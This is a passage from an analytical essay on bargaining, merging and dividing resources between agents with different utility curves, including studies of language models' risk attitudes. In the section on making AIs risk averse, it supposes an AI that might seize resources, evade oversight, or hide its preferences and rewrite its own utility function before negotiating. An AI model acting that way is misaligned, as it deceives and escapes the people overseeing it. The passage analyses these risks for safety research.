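Linear agents can't get a 60/40 division of a cake out of a merged successor, because it gives everything to whoever has the larger weight. Concave agents can. If Alice's weight is *w* and *a* is below 1, the successor maximizes

*w*·*r*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *w*)·(1 − *r*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

It moves resources to Alice until the next bit would add as much to the weighted sum if it went to Bob. Setting the two rates equal gives

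*r*/(1 − *r*) = (*w*/(1 − *w*))<sup>1/(1 − *a*)</sup>.

With a weight of 0.6, *w*/(1 − *w*) is 1.5. If *a* is 0.5, the successor squares this to get 2.25, so Alice receives 2.25/3.25, or 69 percent. If *a* is 0.9, the successor raises 1.5 to the tenth power to get about 58, so Alice receives 98 percent.

| Exponent | Alice's share at weight 0.51 | Alice's share at weight 0.6 | Weight that gives her 60% |
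|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 51% | 60% | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 0.551 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 98% | 0.510 |
| 0.99 | 98% | over 99.9% | 0.501 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | none |

Near an exponent of 0, the curves behave like a logarithm and each party's share equals its weight. At every exponent below 1, the parties can get any division they want by choosing the right weight, so they never need a tie-break or a lottery. But corner solutions disappear only gradually as the exponent falls below 1. Agents with very slightly concave valuations must set their weights almost as precisely as linear agents would, and an error of 0.01 in the weight can still move most of the resource.

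A successor for convex agents prefers giving everything to one party more strongly than a successor for linear agents does. If *a* is 2 and the weights are equal, giving everything to either party scores 0.5 and an even split scores 0.25. With equal weights, a successor for linear agents would be indifferent between these options.

Curvature also affects how much the parties could gain by avoiding a fight. Suppose, as before, that a fight between Alice and Bob would destroy a fifth of the resource and that Alice would have a 60 percent chance of winning the rest. The table shows which deals both would accept if they had the same exponent.

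| Exponent | Value of fighting to Alice and Bob | Shares both accept for Alice | Odds both accept for Alice in a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.26 | none | 0.38 to 0.74 |

Agents with concave utilities dislike the risk of fighting as well as the destruction it causes, so they accept a much wider range of divisions than linear agents do. With square-root utilities, any weight on Alice between about 0.39 and 0.72 gives a successor that both would accept. With squared utilities, Alice would want at least 62 percent of the resource and Bob at least 51 percent, so no division would satisfy both. Both would still prefer some lotteries to fighting, and the range of odds they would accept is wider than for linear agents.

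### One concave party is enough

Suppose Alice has square-root utility and Bob has linear utility. A coin toss for the whole resource gives each of them an expected utility of 0.50. If Alice instead takes a quarter for certain and Bob takes the rest, she still gets √0.25 = 0.50, while he gets 0.75. They can share Bob's gain by giving Alice more. With a third of the resource, for instance, she gets 0.58 and he gets 0.67. Any share for Alice between a quarter and a half leaves both at least as well off as the toss.

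A successor with equal weights would give Alice a quarter of the resource, the point at which the next bit adds as much to her utility as to Bob's. At a weight of 0.55 on Alice, she would get about 37 percent. At two-thirds, she would get everything, so Bob can still end up at the corner solution where he gets nothing. Alice always gets some of the resource if her weight is above zero, because her square-root utility rises so steeply near zero.

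A concave party can make a split worthwhile for a convex one by accepting a smaller share. If Bob's utility is the square of his share, three quarters of the resource is worth 0.56 to him, more than the 0.50 he would expect from the coin flip.

### Agents that would rather gamble

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik describes an agent that would prefer an even chance of getting all the matter to an even split. The agent believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. If *M* is all the matter that anyone could reach, a brain made from half of it would be worth *M*²/4, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2, twice as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but he advises caution about the possibility.

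He lists them among agents that prefer not to compromise, which is true only if "compromise" means dividing the matter. Two such agents could still draw lots instead of fighting, as could Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, whose goals have thresholds.

Such agents can't make the deal safer by giving the loser a consolation prize. A tenth of the matter would be worth only a hundredth of the whole to the loser, and giving it up would cut the winner's utility from 1 to 0.81. They therefore depend completely on the lottery being honest and on the loser keeping the agreement, whereas agents with concave valuations don't need a lottery.

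### The case for linear returns

It is an open question which of these shapes a powerful agent's valuation would have, and much of the relevant writing is about people's moral views. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published in August 2025 by the research organization Forethought, sorts such views by how the most value achievable on each view grows with the available resources. It considers only views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so its curves have the same meaning as the exponents above.

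Of the views that put no upper limit on value, the essay dismisses convex ones as very implausible and concentrates on linear ones. Only linear views imply that, at a large enough scale, each parcel of resources adds value independently of what exists elsewhere. One example is the view that a flourishing life is worth the same however many others there are. On a linear view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about a 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies.

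Linear views have a strange consequence, which is one reason to suppose that value has an upper limit. They imply that a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a flourishing society confined to our solar system. In a discussion of the essay, one participant added a theoretical reason, which is that the most natural extension of expected utility theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires bounded utility.

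A bounded valuation may still curve too little to matter. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, anything humanity could add is a tiny part of the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so Forethought concludes that these views are linear in practice.

Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility are planning to merge and are bargaining over one unit of resource. Each already has 100 other units devoted to its goal, out of reach. On a scale where winning the unit is worth 1, half of it is worth 0.501 and a coin toss for it is worth 0.500. Their successor would divide the unit only if Alice's weight were between about 0.4975 and 0.5025. Outside that range, one party would get all of it, as if both utilities were linear.

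Wealth might also make an agent's utility closer to linear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that someone with several kinds of preference will first spend on those that are quickly satisfied and then, as they get richer, put almost everything else into whichever preference has the slowest diminishing returns. Suppose an agent spends *x* units on its own comfort and *y* on copies of some object, and its utility is 100√*x* + *y*. It buys only comfort until it has spent 2,500 units, after which another unit of comfort adds less than another copy. If it has 2,000 units, its utility is concave in its wealth. If it has a million, it spends 99.75 percent on copies, and its utility is linear for nearly everything it might win or lose.

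That argument doesn't require the agent to be selfless. Forethought points out that a person could also want ever more years of bliss, or galaxies to own as collector's items. Giving by today's billionaires is weak evidence either way. The essay estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. This suggests that great wealth doesn't make people altruistic, but it doesn't show how quickly the value of their other spending diminishes.

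If the leading goals are linear, the prospects for bargaining are poor. Forethought thinks two linear views are especially unlikely to gain much from trade, since each probably has its own very specific best use for every resource. Agents that want different resources are an exception. Two linear parties could still avoid the costs of a fight.

### The case for diminishing returns

Valuations may instead be concave. Tomasik expects an agent to satisfy its most important concerns first and spend later resources on less and less important ones. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that a logarithmic scale is often more appropriate for large quantities of resources. On that scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

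Agents with logarithmic utility have very strong reasons to split a prize that is large compared with what they have. If an agent has one unit of resource and could win 1,000 more on a coin toss, the toss is worth the same to it as having √(1 × 1,001), or about 31.6, units for certain. It would therefore accept just over 3 percent of the prize instead of the toss. If a successor weighted two such agents' utilities at 0.6 and 0.4, it would give them almost exactly 60 and 40 percent of the prize.

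These agents have the same utility function as the ones that could hardly benefit from splitting, but those already had 100 times as much as the prize. The benefit of splitting therefore depends as much on how much of an agent's utility curve the bargain covers as on whether its returns diminish. How much the bargain covers depends on what the agent counts. An AI that cares only about what it achieves itself may start from almost nothing, while one that cares about the total in a vast universe may add very little to that total.

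One of Ngo's critics expected realistic agents to have a curved frontier, because their preferences are more complex than caring linearly about one cake. A merger that maximized a weighted sum would then usually be the best deal, with no need for a coin flip. Another participant in the debate put most of the weight on linear returns, and so was not persuaded by the argument that a big universe has enough for everyone.

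The agents that value comfort and copies show how both could be partly right. Suppose two of them merge to share a million units, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The successor gives the second agent about 2,308 units, all for comfort, and spends the rest on the first. The second agent's complex preferences keep it from getting nothing, but its utility is less than 1 percent of what an even split would give it, so it would have good reason to refuse the merger.

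A peaceful division is most likely when one party is easy to satisfy. In Forethought's classification, the value such a party places on humanity's achievements has a low upper limit. In an illustrative table in the essay, a flourishing society within our solar system is worth 80 percent of the best feasible future on a view of this kind, compared with 0.01 percent on an unbounded one. Forethought imagines giving the easily satisfied group the Milky Way and the other group all the remaining galaxies. Each group then has nearly everything it wants, even if the first is much larger.

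Relying on such views has two problems. First, Forethought considers them implausible as ethics. They can, for example, rank an option below another that has no better chance of reaching any level of goodness. Second, and more important for a merger, a party whose limit applies only to good things, and which counts bad things separately, would not be satisfied with its own galaxy. It would still care about any suffering in the other 20 billion, and even a tiny fraction of them devoted to something terrible could outweigh everything good in its share. The power calculations above, however, assume that each party cares only about its own part.

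We also can't infer much about an AI's utility function from arguments about which moral views are plausible. An AI might end up with a convex utility function because of how developers trained it, even if no philosopher would defend one.

### What language models' choices reveal

Several studies have measured how current language models choose between uncertain options. In *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a utility function describes such choices at all. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, and fitted a score to each outcome.

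The fitted scores correctly predicted 92 percent of GPT-4o's preferences between pairs held out of the fitting, compared with about 50 percent for a program that answered at random. More capable models also came closer to expected utility theory, in that a lottery's score was nearer to the average score of its prizes.

To compare goods such as lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the scores for different quantities of each good, and report that it often fits very well. An agent with such a curve would be indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, although the gamble saves 505 on average. The curve implies strongly diminishing returns, but for lives and people's wellbeing rather than for resources that a model could use for a goal of its own. The scores also come from how reliably a model picks one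 outcome over another, so they match its attitude to gambles only as far as it satisfies expected utility theory, which the smaller models did poorly. The models may also have assumed different starting points, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured attitudes to risk directly by asking twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and variation. A typical choice was between an average return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The model had to answer with a single letter. For models with public weights, they read the strength of each preference from the scores the model computes before it answers. For the others, they estimated it from repeated answers.

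All twelve models were risk averse, to a degree that varied by company. Their rankings were consistent, and they almost never preferred an investment that was worse in both respects. But moving an investment to a different place on the menu could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that was plainly worse. Buchanan and Foster found that these effects mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent, which is where a merger between linear agents would be most fragile.

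Their estimates assume one form of utility function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) instead proposes fitting many forms, including linear, power and quadratic ones, to a model's choices and inferring its attitude to risk from the fitted curve.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) estimated the certain payment that a model values as much as a gamble. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, with equal chances, and the certain payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as perfectly risk neutral. The certain payments rose one token at a time, so a model that switches between 9 and 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. By this measure, newer OpenAI models value tokens linearly.

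The result was different with dollars. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality at every amount. The four frontier models became more risk-averse as the amounts rose.

| Model | Share of the average it gives up for certainty at $10 | At $10 million |
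|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

An agent with utility *r*<sup>*a*</sup> would give up 8 percent on these gambles if *a* were about 0.4, and a logarithmic agent would give up 13 percent. If the attitudes at $10 million also applied to resources, a successor would divide the resources fairly evenly between two such agents unless their weights were very unequal. But no single exponent fits any of the four models, because an agent with a power utility function would give up the same percentage at every scale.

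Some models' attitudes also depended on who would benefit. In the token game, Opus 5 was indifferent at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a person. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was indifferent at 9.60 and 7.76, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol was indifferent at 9.50 in both cases. An AI negotiating a merger for itself might therefore be closer to linear than its behavior as a financial adviser suggests.

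Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to testing a model's own resources when they told it that its tokens would determine how many extra processor cores it received. This made Opus 5 and Kimi K3 more cautious, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't react. Across all the consequences they tried, including money for a person, 18 of the 20 comparisons that showed a reliable change were towards caution.

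Some studies found no common direction in models' risk attitudes. In one task from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models were more risk averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models were strongly risk seeking. All the models also distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even likelier. An agent that does this isn't maximizing expected utility, so we can't infer the curvature of a utility function directly from its choices. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models chose more cautiously when they believed a situation was riskier, but differed systematically in how cautious they were and how strongly they reacted.

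Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models in the token game simply calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. Earlier models came closer to neutrality when the format made that calculation easy, for example when they could reason before answering. If so, the models are solving an arithmetic problem and their answers may not reflect their preferences, so the game does not show that advanced models are becoming linear agents. The caution over large sums also has rival explanations. The models may be copying how people write about money, or training may have made them careful when a decision sounds important.

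The tests were also limited because their payoffs were hypothetical. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even chances, and they note that their method can't distinguish disliking risk from having little use for more of the good. Expected utility theory represents both with the same concave curve, and a successor would treat them alike. The results show that a model's apparent curve depends on the currency, the amount and the beneficiary, but they don't show how an agent with a settled goal of its own would value a galaxy.

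### Making AIs risk averse on purpose

Developers might be able to choose which shape a model's valuations take. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model with public weights, training it further on chosen examples to give it a preset attitude to risk. Its later choices between investments closely matched their targets.

An AI with concave utility would be easier to make peace with than one with linear or convex utility. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of seizing all of a resource and would otherwise get nothing. If its utility is linear, it will need at least 10 percent of the resource to give up the attempt. With square-root utility it will settle for 1 percent, and with squared utility it will want about 32 percent. Mikaelson and colleagues raise the related worry that risk-tolerant AIs may be willing to break rules or evade oversight if the possible gain is large enough.

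But a preference that developers install in one setting may not hold in another. Buchanan and Foster tested their fine-tuned model on the kind of choice they had trained it to make. The frontier models' changing attitudes to dollars and tokens also give little reason to assume that caution about investments would extend to control of resources. Even an AI that was reliably cautious about small shares might measure its gains against the total in a large universe, and so value them almost linearly.

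Caution also weakens a party's position in a bargain. Suppose that an AI with square-root utility and one with linear utility are dividing a resource, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule maximizes √*r* × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the cautious AI's share, so the cautious AI gets a third. If it could convince the other AI that it was linear too, the same rule would give it half, so it has a reason to hide its caution or to rewrite its own utility function before negotiating. Its developers would have to prevent both, which would leave it with the smaller share.

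## Unlike resources, shared goods and hybrid outcomes

Alice and Bob's frontier is a straight line because every piece of cake is worth the same to both of them. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack also add up the values of their goods, but they want different ones, so a wide range of weights suited them both. Parties with linear utilities can do much better than an even split or a coin toss if they want different things, or if one use of a resource serves them both.

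### Sorting resources by who values them more

A forum proposal called "stratified utopia" would divide the universe between two kinds of human values. Mundane values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, mostly concern life near Earth in the near future. Exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, benefit more from distant galaxies because there are so many of them. The proposal would therefore use nearby resources to satisfy mundane values and distant resources to satisfy exotic ones.

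The proposal's author illustrates this with two linear utility functions. If exotic values get a fraction *x* of the nearby resources and a fraction *y* of the distant ones, the utilities are

*U*<sub>mundane</sub> = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

*U*<sub>exotic</sub> = *x* + 100*y*.

Each party values all the resources of its favorite kind at 100 and all the resources of the other kind at 1.

| Arrangement | Mundane | Exotic |
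|---|---|---|
| Even split of both kinds | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Coin toss for everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Nearby to mundane, distant to exotic | 100 | 100 |
| Nearby to exotic, distant to mundane | 1 | 1 |

If each resource goes to the party that values it more, each party gets 99 percent of what it would get from total victory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select this division if the parties would otherwise split everything evenly.

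A merged successor also selects this division, giving the nearby resources to mundane values and the distant resources to exotic values, unless one weight is more than 100 times the other. Past that threshold, the values with the larger weight get everything. With a single cake, by contrast, moving a weight from 0.49 to 0.51 was enough to transfer everything.

The parties don't need to differ this much. Suppose each values its favorite kind of resource *k* times as much as the other kind, and their weights add up to 1.

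| *k* | Share of total victory from an even split | From sorting | Weights on either party that select sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 only, as a tie |
| 1.1 | 50% | 52% | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 0.01 to 0.99 |

The last column also shows when both parties would rather sort than fight a war that destroys nothing. When *k* is 2, for example, both prefer sorting if neither has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. If they set their weights equal to their chances of winning, the successor will sort the resources whenever both would agree to it.

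A stronger party will want more than its favorite resource. If A has a 75 percent chance of winning and *k* is 2, A needs its favorite resource and a quarter of B's. That still leaves B with twice what it could expect from fighting. But dividing B's favorite resource raises the cake problem again, so the parties would have to divide it themselves or draw lots between two successors.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists several differences that could make such trades possible. Some groups might want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Impatient groups could use resources first, and groups that don't mind waiting could use them later. Some groups might also be more willing than others to bet on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

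Both parties can do better than an even split when only one of them cares which resources it gets. Suppose A values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while B values each kind at 50.5. If A takes three quarters of the nearby resources and B takes everything else, A gets 75 and B gets about 63. An even split would give each of them 50.5.

"Stratified Utopia" gives its scenario only about a 5 percent chance of happening, roughly the product of four guesses: 75 percent that resources go to whoever values them most, 50 percent that the two kinds of values have comparable power, 45 percent that they keep wanting different resources, and 30 percent that the arrangement lasts. Whether the frontier bulges depends on the third guess. If rich people come to want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, which Forethought considers possible, then satisfying their self-interest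 also takes galaxies, and the two parties compete for the same resources.

### One use that serves both

Sometimes the parties want the same resource, but one way of using it would benefit them both. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. For instance, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

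Suppose two parties with linear utilities each value total victory at 1 and the other's victory at 0, and devoting everything to the hybrid is worth *h* to each. An even split and a coin toss are both worth 0.5 to each party. If *h* is above 0.5, the hybrid is better than both, and a successor selects it whenever each party's weight is between 1 − *h* and *h*. If *h* is below 0.5, the hybrid is worse than both and no weights select it.

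A hybrid can help even if one party likes it much less than the other. Suppose it is worth 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B. B would refuse to devote everything to it, since a coin toss for the whole resource is worth 0.5 to B. But if the parties devote two thirds of the resource to the hybrid and give B the rest, A gets 0.6 and B gets about 0.53.

Tomasik describes two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if this eliminates most wild habitats. Each movement has an even chance of winning and values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

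They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some of every species and provide robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory, so each side would get 60 for certain.

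This deal is partly sorting, because the movements remove the insects and spare the large mammals, and partly a hybrid, because a robot animal that cannot suffer gives both sides something they want. Tomasik attributes the gains partly to diminishing returns, but sorting could produce the same numbers without them. If the insects account for 60 percent of the suffering and 40 percent of what the ecologists value, removing just the insects gives both sides 60, even if their utilities are linear.

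A successor would choose this deal at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and both movements would accept it if neither had more than a 60 percent chance of winning. Those chances can change. Tomasik, who wants to reduce wild-animal suffering, would not settle early for too little, because he thinks his small movement could grow.

Parties with similar values may have fewer hybrids available. In another of Forethought's examples, two people both care about worship but have different gods, and no single activity serves as worship of both. Either would probably gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

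Sorting and hybrids can at most double what two equally strong linear parties would get from an even split, because an even split already gives each party half of its maximum. To gain a hundredfold, a group would need at least 100 members and a use of resources that is nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that such a hybrid is unlikely to exist, but that large groups could gain this much in another way.

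### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it to run simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or to create something that everyone values, which the essay calls "consensium". Consensium might be a civilization of happy, flourishing people. Everyone values both goods linearly, but they value their own self-sims 1,000 times as much as consensium, and they hardly value other people's self-sims at all.

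If a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each person, a galaxy of their own self-sims is worth 1,000. Without a deal, everyone makes self-sims and gets 1,000. If everyone makes consensium instead, each gets a million, or 1,000 times as much.

This is the same comparison as with the hybrid, but with more parties. Devoting everything to consensium is worth a thousandth of total victory to each person. Two people would do better with an equal split, which gives them half each, but a million people would get only a millionth each that way, so consensium is better for them. In general, a shared good is better than an equal split among *n* linear parties if it is worth more than 1/*n* of total victory to each of them.

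A successor that gave the million people equal weights would make only consensium. It would do the same with unequal weights as long as nobody had more than a thousandth of the total. If anyone did, it would fill all million galaxies with simulations of whoever had the largest weight.

In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and every good costs the same per unit. They also want food, shelter and other basics, which have diminishing returns. This time they value self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium.

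| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Acting together makes each person nearly twice as well off by their own standards. The gain is much smaller than in the first example because the group is only twice the size needed to make consensium worthwhile.

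However, everyone would prefer others to contribute. In the million-person example, someone who keeps making self-sims while the others make consensium gets 1,000,999 instead of 1,000,000. A merger prevents this among its members, because none of them has a galaxy left to use. But anyone who stays out of the merger still benefits from the consensium, so people can free-ride by not joining. They might even modify themselves to stop valuing consensium so that they have no reason to contribute. Forethought considers taxation the most reliable remedy and is less hopeful about voluntary contracts than it was at first.

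The essay also discusses how consensium could be produced without a deal or a merger. Under some decision theories, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If the universe contains enough such agents, an agent that makes consensium has reason to expect others to make much more of it. It can't expect to free-ride, because the others would too. This works only if the agents accept that kind of reasoning and their choices are sufficiently correlated.

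Even people who share a good may prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of self-sims at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If a billion compatriots each contribute a unit to the nation, the nationalist gets 10 million in utility. If all 10 billion people contribute to consensium instead, the nationalist gets only 1 million. If the world consisted of ten such nations, a successor with equal weights would spend everything on national benefits but would be indifferent about which nation received them, so the nations would face the same problem as Alice and Bob.

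Forethought's result also depends on how people spend. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to causes they share with others, regardless of how much good each dollar does. Coordination makes consensium cheaper, but wouldn't change how much these people spend on it.

### Why many small pieces make lotteries unnecessary

Splitting a uniform cake and tossing a coin for it are equally good. A mathematical result extends this to resources whose parts are worth different amounts to different parties. Suppose that each party's utility is the sum of the values of the pieces it receives, and that the parties can always cut a valuable piece into smaller valuable pieces. Then the set of utilities they can reach by dividing the resource is convex, so a single division can give them for certain whatever utilities they could expect from a lottery over divisions. Allaart, in *Bounds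 on the Non-convexity of Ranges of Vector Measures with Atoms*, traces the result from Lyapunov's convexity theorem to work by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz and by Dubins and Spanier, who applied it to fair division in 1961.

Two parties who would otherwise toss a coin for a whole territory can divide it instead, but they need to find a part that both consider exactly half of the total value, even though they value different places. They can lay the territory out in a line and slide a window along it, adjusting its width so that it always contains half of the value to A. The window starts over the first half of A's value and ends over the second half. If the first half is worth 70 percent of the total to B, the window's value to B goes from 70 percent to 30 percent as it slides, so at some point it must be exactly 50 percent. One party then takes the land inside the window and the other takes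 the rest.

Peng Dai and Feinberg (2010) use a sliding window of this kind in a related proof in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets and Purification of Transition Probabilities*. They also describe a more general result. Even if a separate lottery assigned each piece of the resource, however small, with odds that varied from piece to piece, some fixed division would give every party the same expected value as the lotteries.

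The parties can usually do better than the coin toss. Suppose the value of land to A rises steadily from zero at the southern end of a territory, while its value to B falls steadily to zero at the northern end. A successor draws a border and gives A everything north of it, a share of the land equal to A's weight. At equal weights, each party gets 75 percent of the value of the whole territory. Changing A's weight from 0.5 to 0.51 gives A about 76 percent and B about 74 percent, so small errors in the weights have little effect on either party.

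This makes it much easier to agree on a merger. If a fight would destroy a fifth of everything and A would have a 60 percent chance of winning the rest, both parties would accept any weight on A between about 0.28 and 0.82. With the uniform cake and the same fight, unequal weights always led one of them to refuse.

Real resources often come as discrete objects. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives an example in which Alice values a farm at 4, a house at 2.5 and a car at 1, and Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. The paper ranks the objects by the ratio of Alice's value to Bob's. Every efficient division gives Alice the objects above some threshold and Bob those below it. The two need to share at most one object, the one at the threshold.

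The weights set the threshold for who gets each good. With equal weights, a successor gives Alice the farm and the house, and Bob the car. If Bob's weight is more than 1.25 times Alice's, the house goes to Bob. In either case, both get more than half of what they could have had, without sharing anything.

Sorting can't help if the parties value everything in the same proportions. Even finding an equal division of whole objects is then computationally hard, because it means finding a subset of the objects worth exactly half the total. But Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi found that more than half of the real cases in data from a fair-division website had a fair and efficient division that needed less sharing than the worst case requires.

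Allaart shows that when two parties divide a set of indivisible pieces, some fixed division always gives each party a value that differs from what it would expect from a lottery by at most half the value of the largest piece. If no piece is worth more than 1 percent of the total to either party, each loses at most half a percent of the total by forgoing a lottery. With billions of galaxies to divide, the loss could be negligible.

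The same thing happens when parties have many separate disputes. Suppose A and B have 100 disputes, each with possible outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Each party can win 50 and average 5 per dispute without a coin toss. The Shapley–Folkman lemma, which Allaart uses in his proofs, implies that two parties settling many disputes at once never need to draw lots over more than two of them.

These results depend on the values adding up. The paperclip and staple AIs' values don't, so those two still need a lottery.

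### Things that won't divide

If the largest piece is most of what the parties care about, Allaart's limit offers little comfort, and they may still need a lottery.

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi think lotteries are reasonable for things of low value, such as places on a course, but not for houses or jewels. They doubt that two siblings who inherit three houses would agree to toss a coin for the third. Such reluctance would suggest diminishing returns or distrust of the coin. The siblings could instead own the third house jointly and live in it at different times. Shared property takes effort to manage, so their method is designed to share as few objects as possible.

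Contested holy sites are harder to share. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. Neither group would accept a distant galaxy as compensation. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, but that they may give up one sacred thing for another. Two groups with claims to several sites could therefore divide them if each group cared most about a different one. If both care most about the same site, the remaining options are a hybrid, such as shared use, or a lottery, which believers might find offensive.

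### Objections across the border

A partition lets each party's goal govern its own share, but this may not satisfy a party that also cares what happens in the other's share. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) models such cases by giving each party a value for each item going to each possible recipient, then adding these values up. *Externalities in Chore Division* (2023) studies how to divide chores when parties are also made worse off by what others receive.

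Suppose that having all the resources is worth 1 to either party, and that the other party having them is worth −0.6. An even split gives each 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A coin toss for everything also averages 0.2, so objections that add up in this way don't favor a lottery over a split. They do favor hybrids. A hybrid worth 0.4 to each party would lose to a split if neither minded what the other did, but here it is twice as good. (The rule that a hybrid must be worth more than half still holds if we measure from the other party's total victory. On that scale, 0.4 is 62.5 percent of the way from −0.6 to 1.)

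If each party dislikes the other's use of resources more than it likes its own, both may prefer to leave all the resources unused. For example, if each values the other's use at −1.5 instead of −0.6, an even split is worth −0.25 to each party, and an empty universe is worth 0.

The parties can often reduce this harm without giving up the split. Suppose each could change how it uses its share, losing a tenth of its own value but reducing the harm to the other from 0.6 to 0.1. If both made the change, an even split would be worth 0.4 to each instead of 0.2. Neither has a reason to make it under a partition that sets no conditions on use. A merged successor would make the change because it counts the harm to both, but it would also give everything to the party with the larger weight. A partition with enforced conditions can require the change and keep the split.

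One critic of stratified utopia thought that some disagreements leave no room for compromise. Someone who sees the natural world as full of suffering may want AI to manage all of it, while someone else would regard life in a fully managed environment as torture. The proposal's author replied that people who worry about wild-animal suffering usually care about the total amount, so they would value distant galaxies far more than Earth. That may be true of many of them, but it is an empirical claim, and the critic asked for evidence. The reply also works only if the other side doesn't want to fill those galaxies with wilderness.

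The author accepts that this reply fails when one party has an absolute objection. Suppose A's utility is 1 if there is no suffering anywhere on Earth and 0 otherwise, while B values wilderness on Earth linearly and all wilderness contains some suffering. Any partition that leaves B some wilderness is worth 0 to A, but a coin toss for the whole Earth gives each party an expected utility of 0.5. The parties therefore need a lottery, as the paperclip and staple AIs do, even though B would be content with half of the Earth.

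A party that cares about another party's share is also easier to threaten. In one of Forethought's examples, somebody who is indifferent to animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who cares about them hands over resources. Suppose A and B each hold half of everything, and B can make a unit of resource 100 times as bad for A as A could make it good. B could then use 1 percent of its own half to cancel out everything A achieves. A merged successor that gave A's utility any weight would have no reason to carry out such a threat, since that would harm A without benefiting B. But B can still use the threat during negotiations to get a larger weight for its own utility.

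## Mergers between agents with different beliefs

Parties that want different resources can both gain if each takes the ones it wants. Parties that disagree about facts can also both gain if each gets what it wants in the circumstances it considers likely. A successor that uses fixed weights or averages the parties' beliefs misses this second kind of gain.

### The locked safe

Dai gave a second example, alongside the paperclips and staples, in the message where he turned against his own proposal. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is because they started from different priors (the probabilities an agent holds before it sees the evidence).

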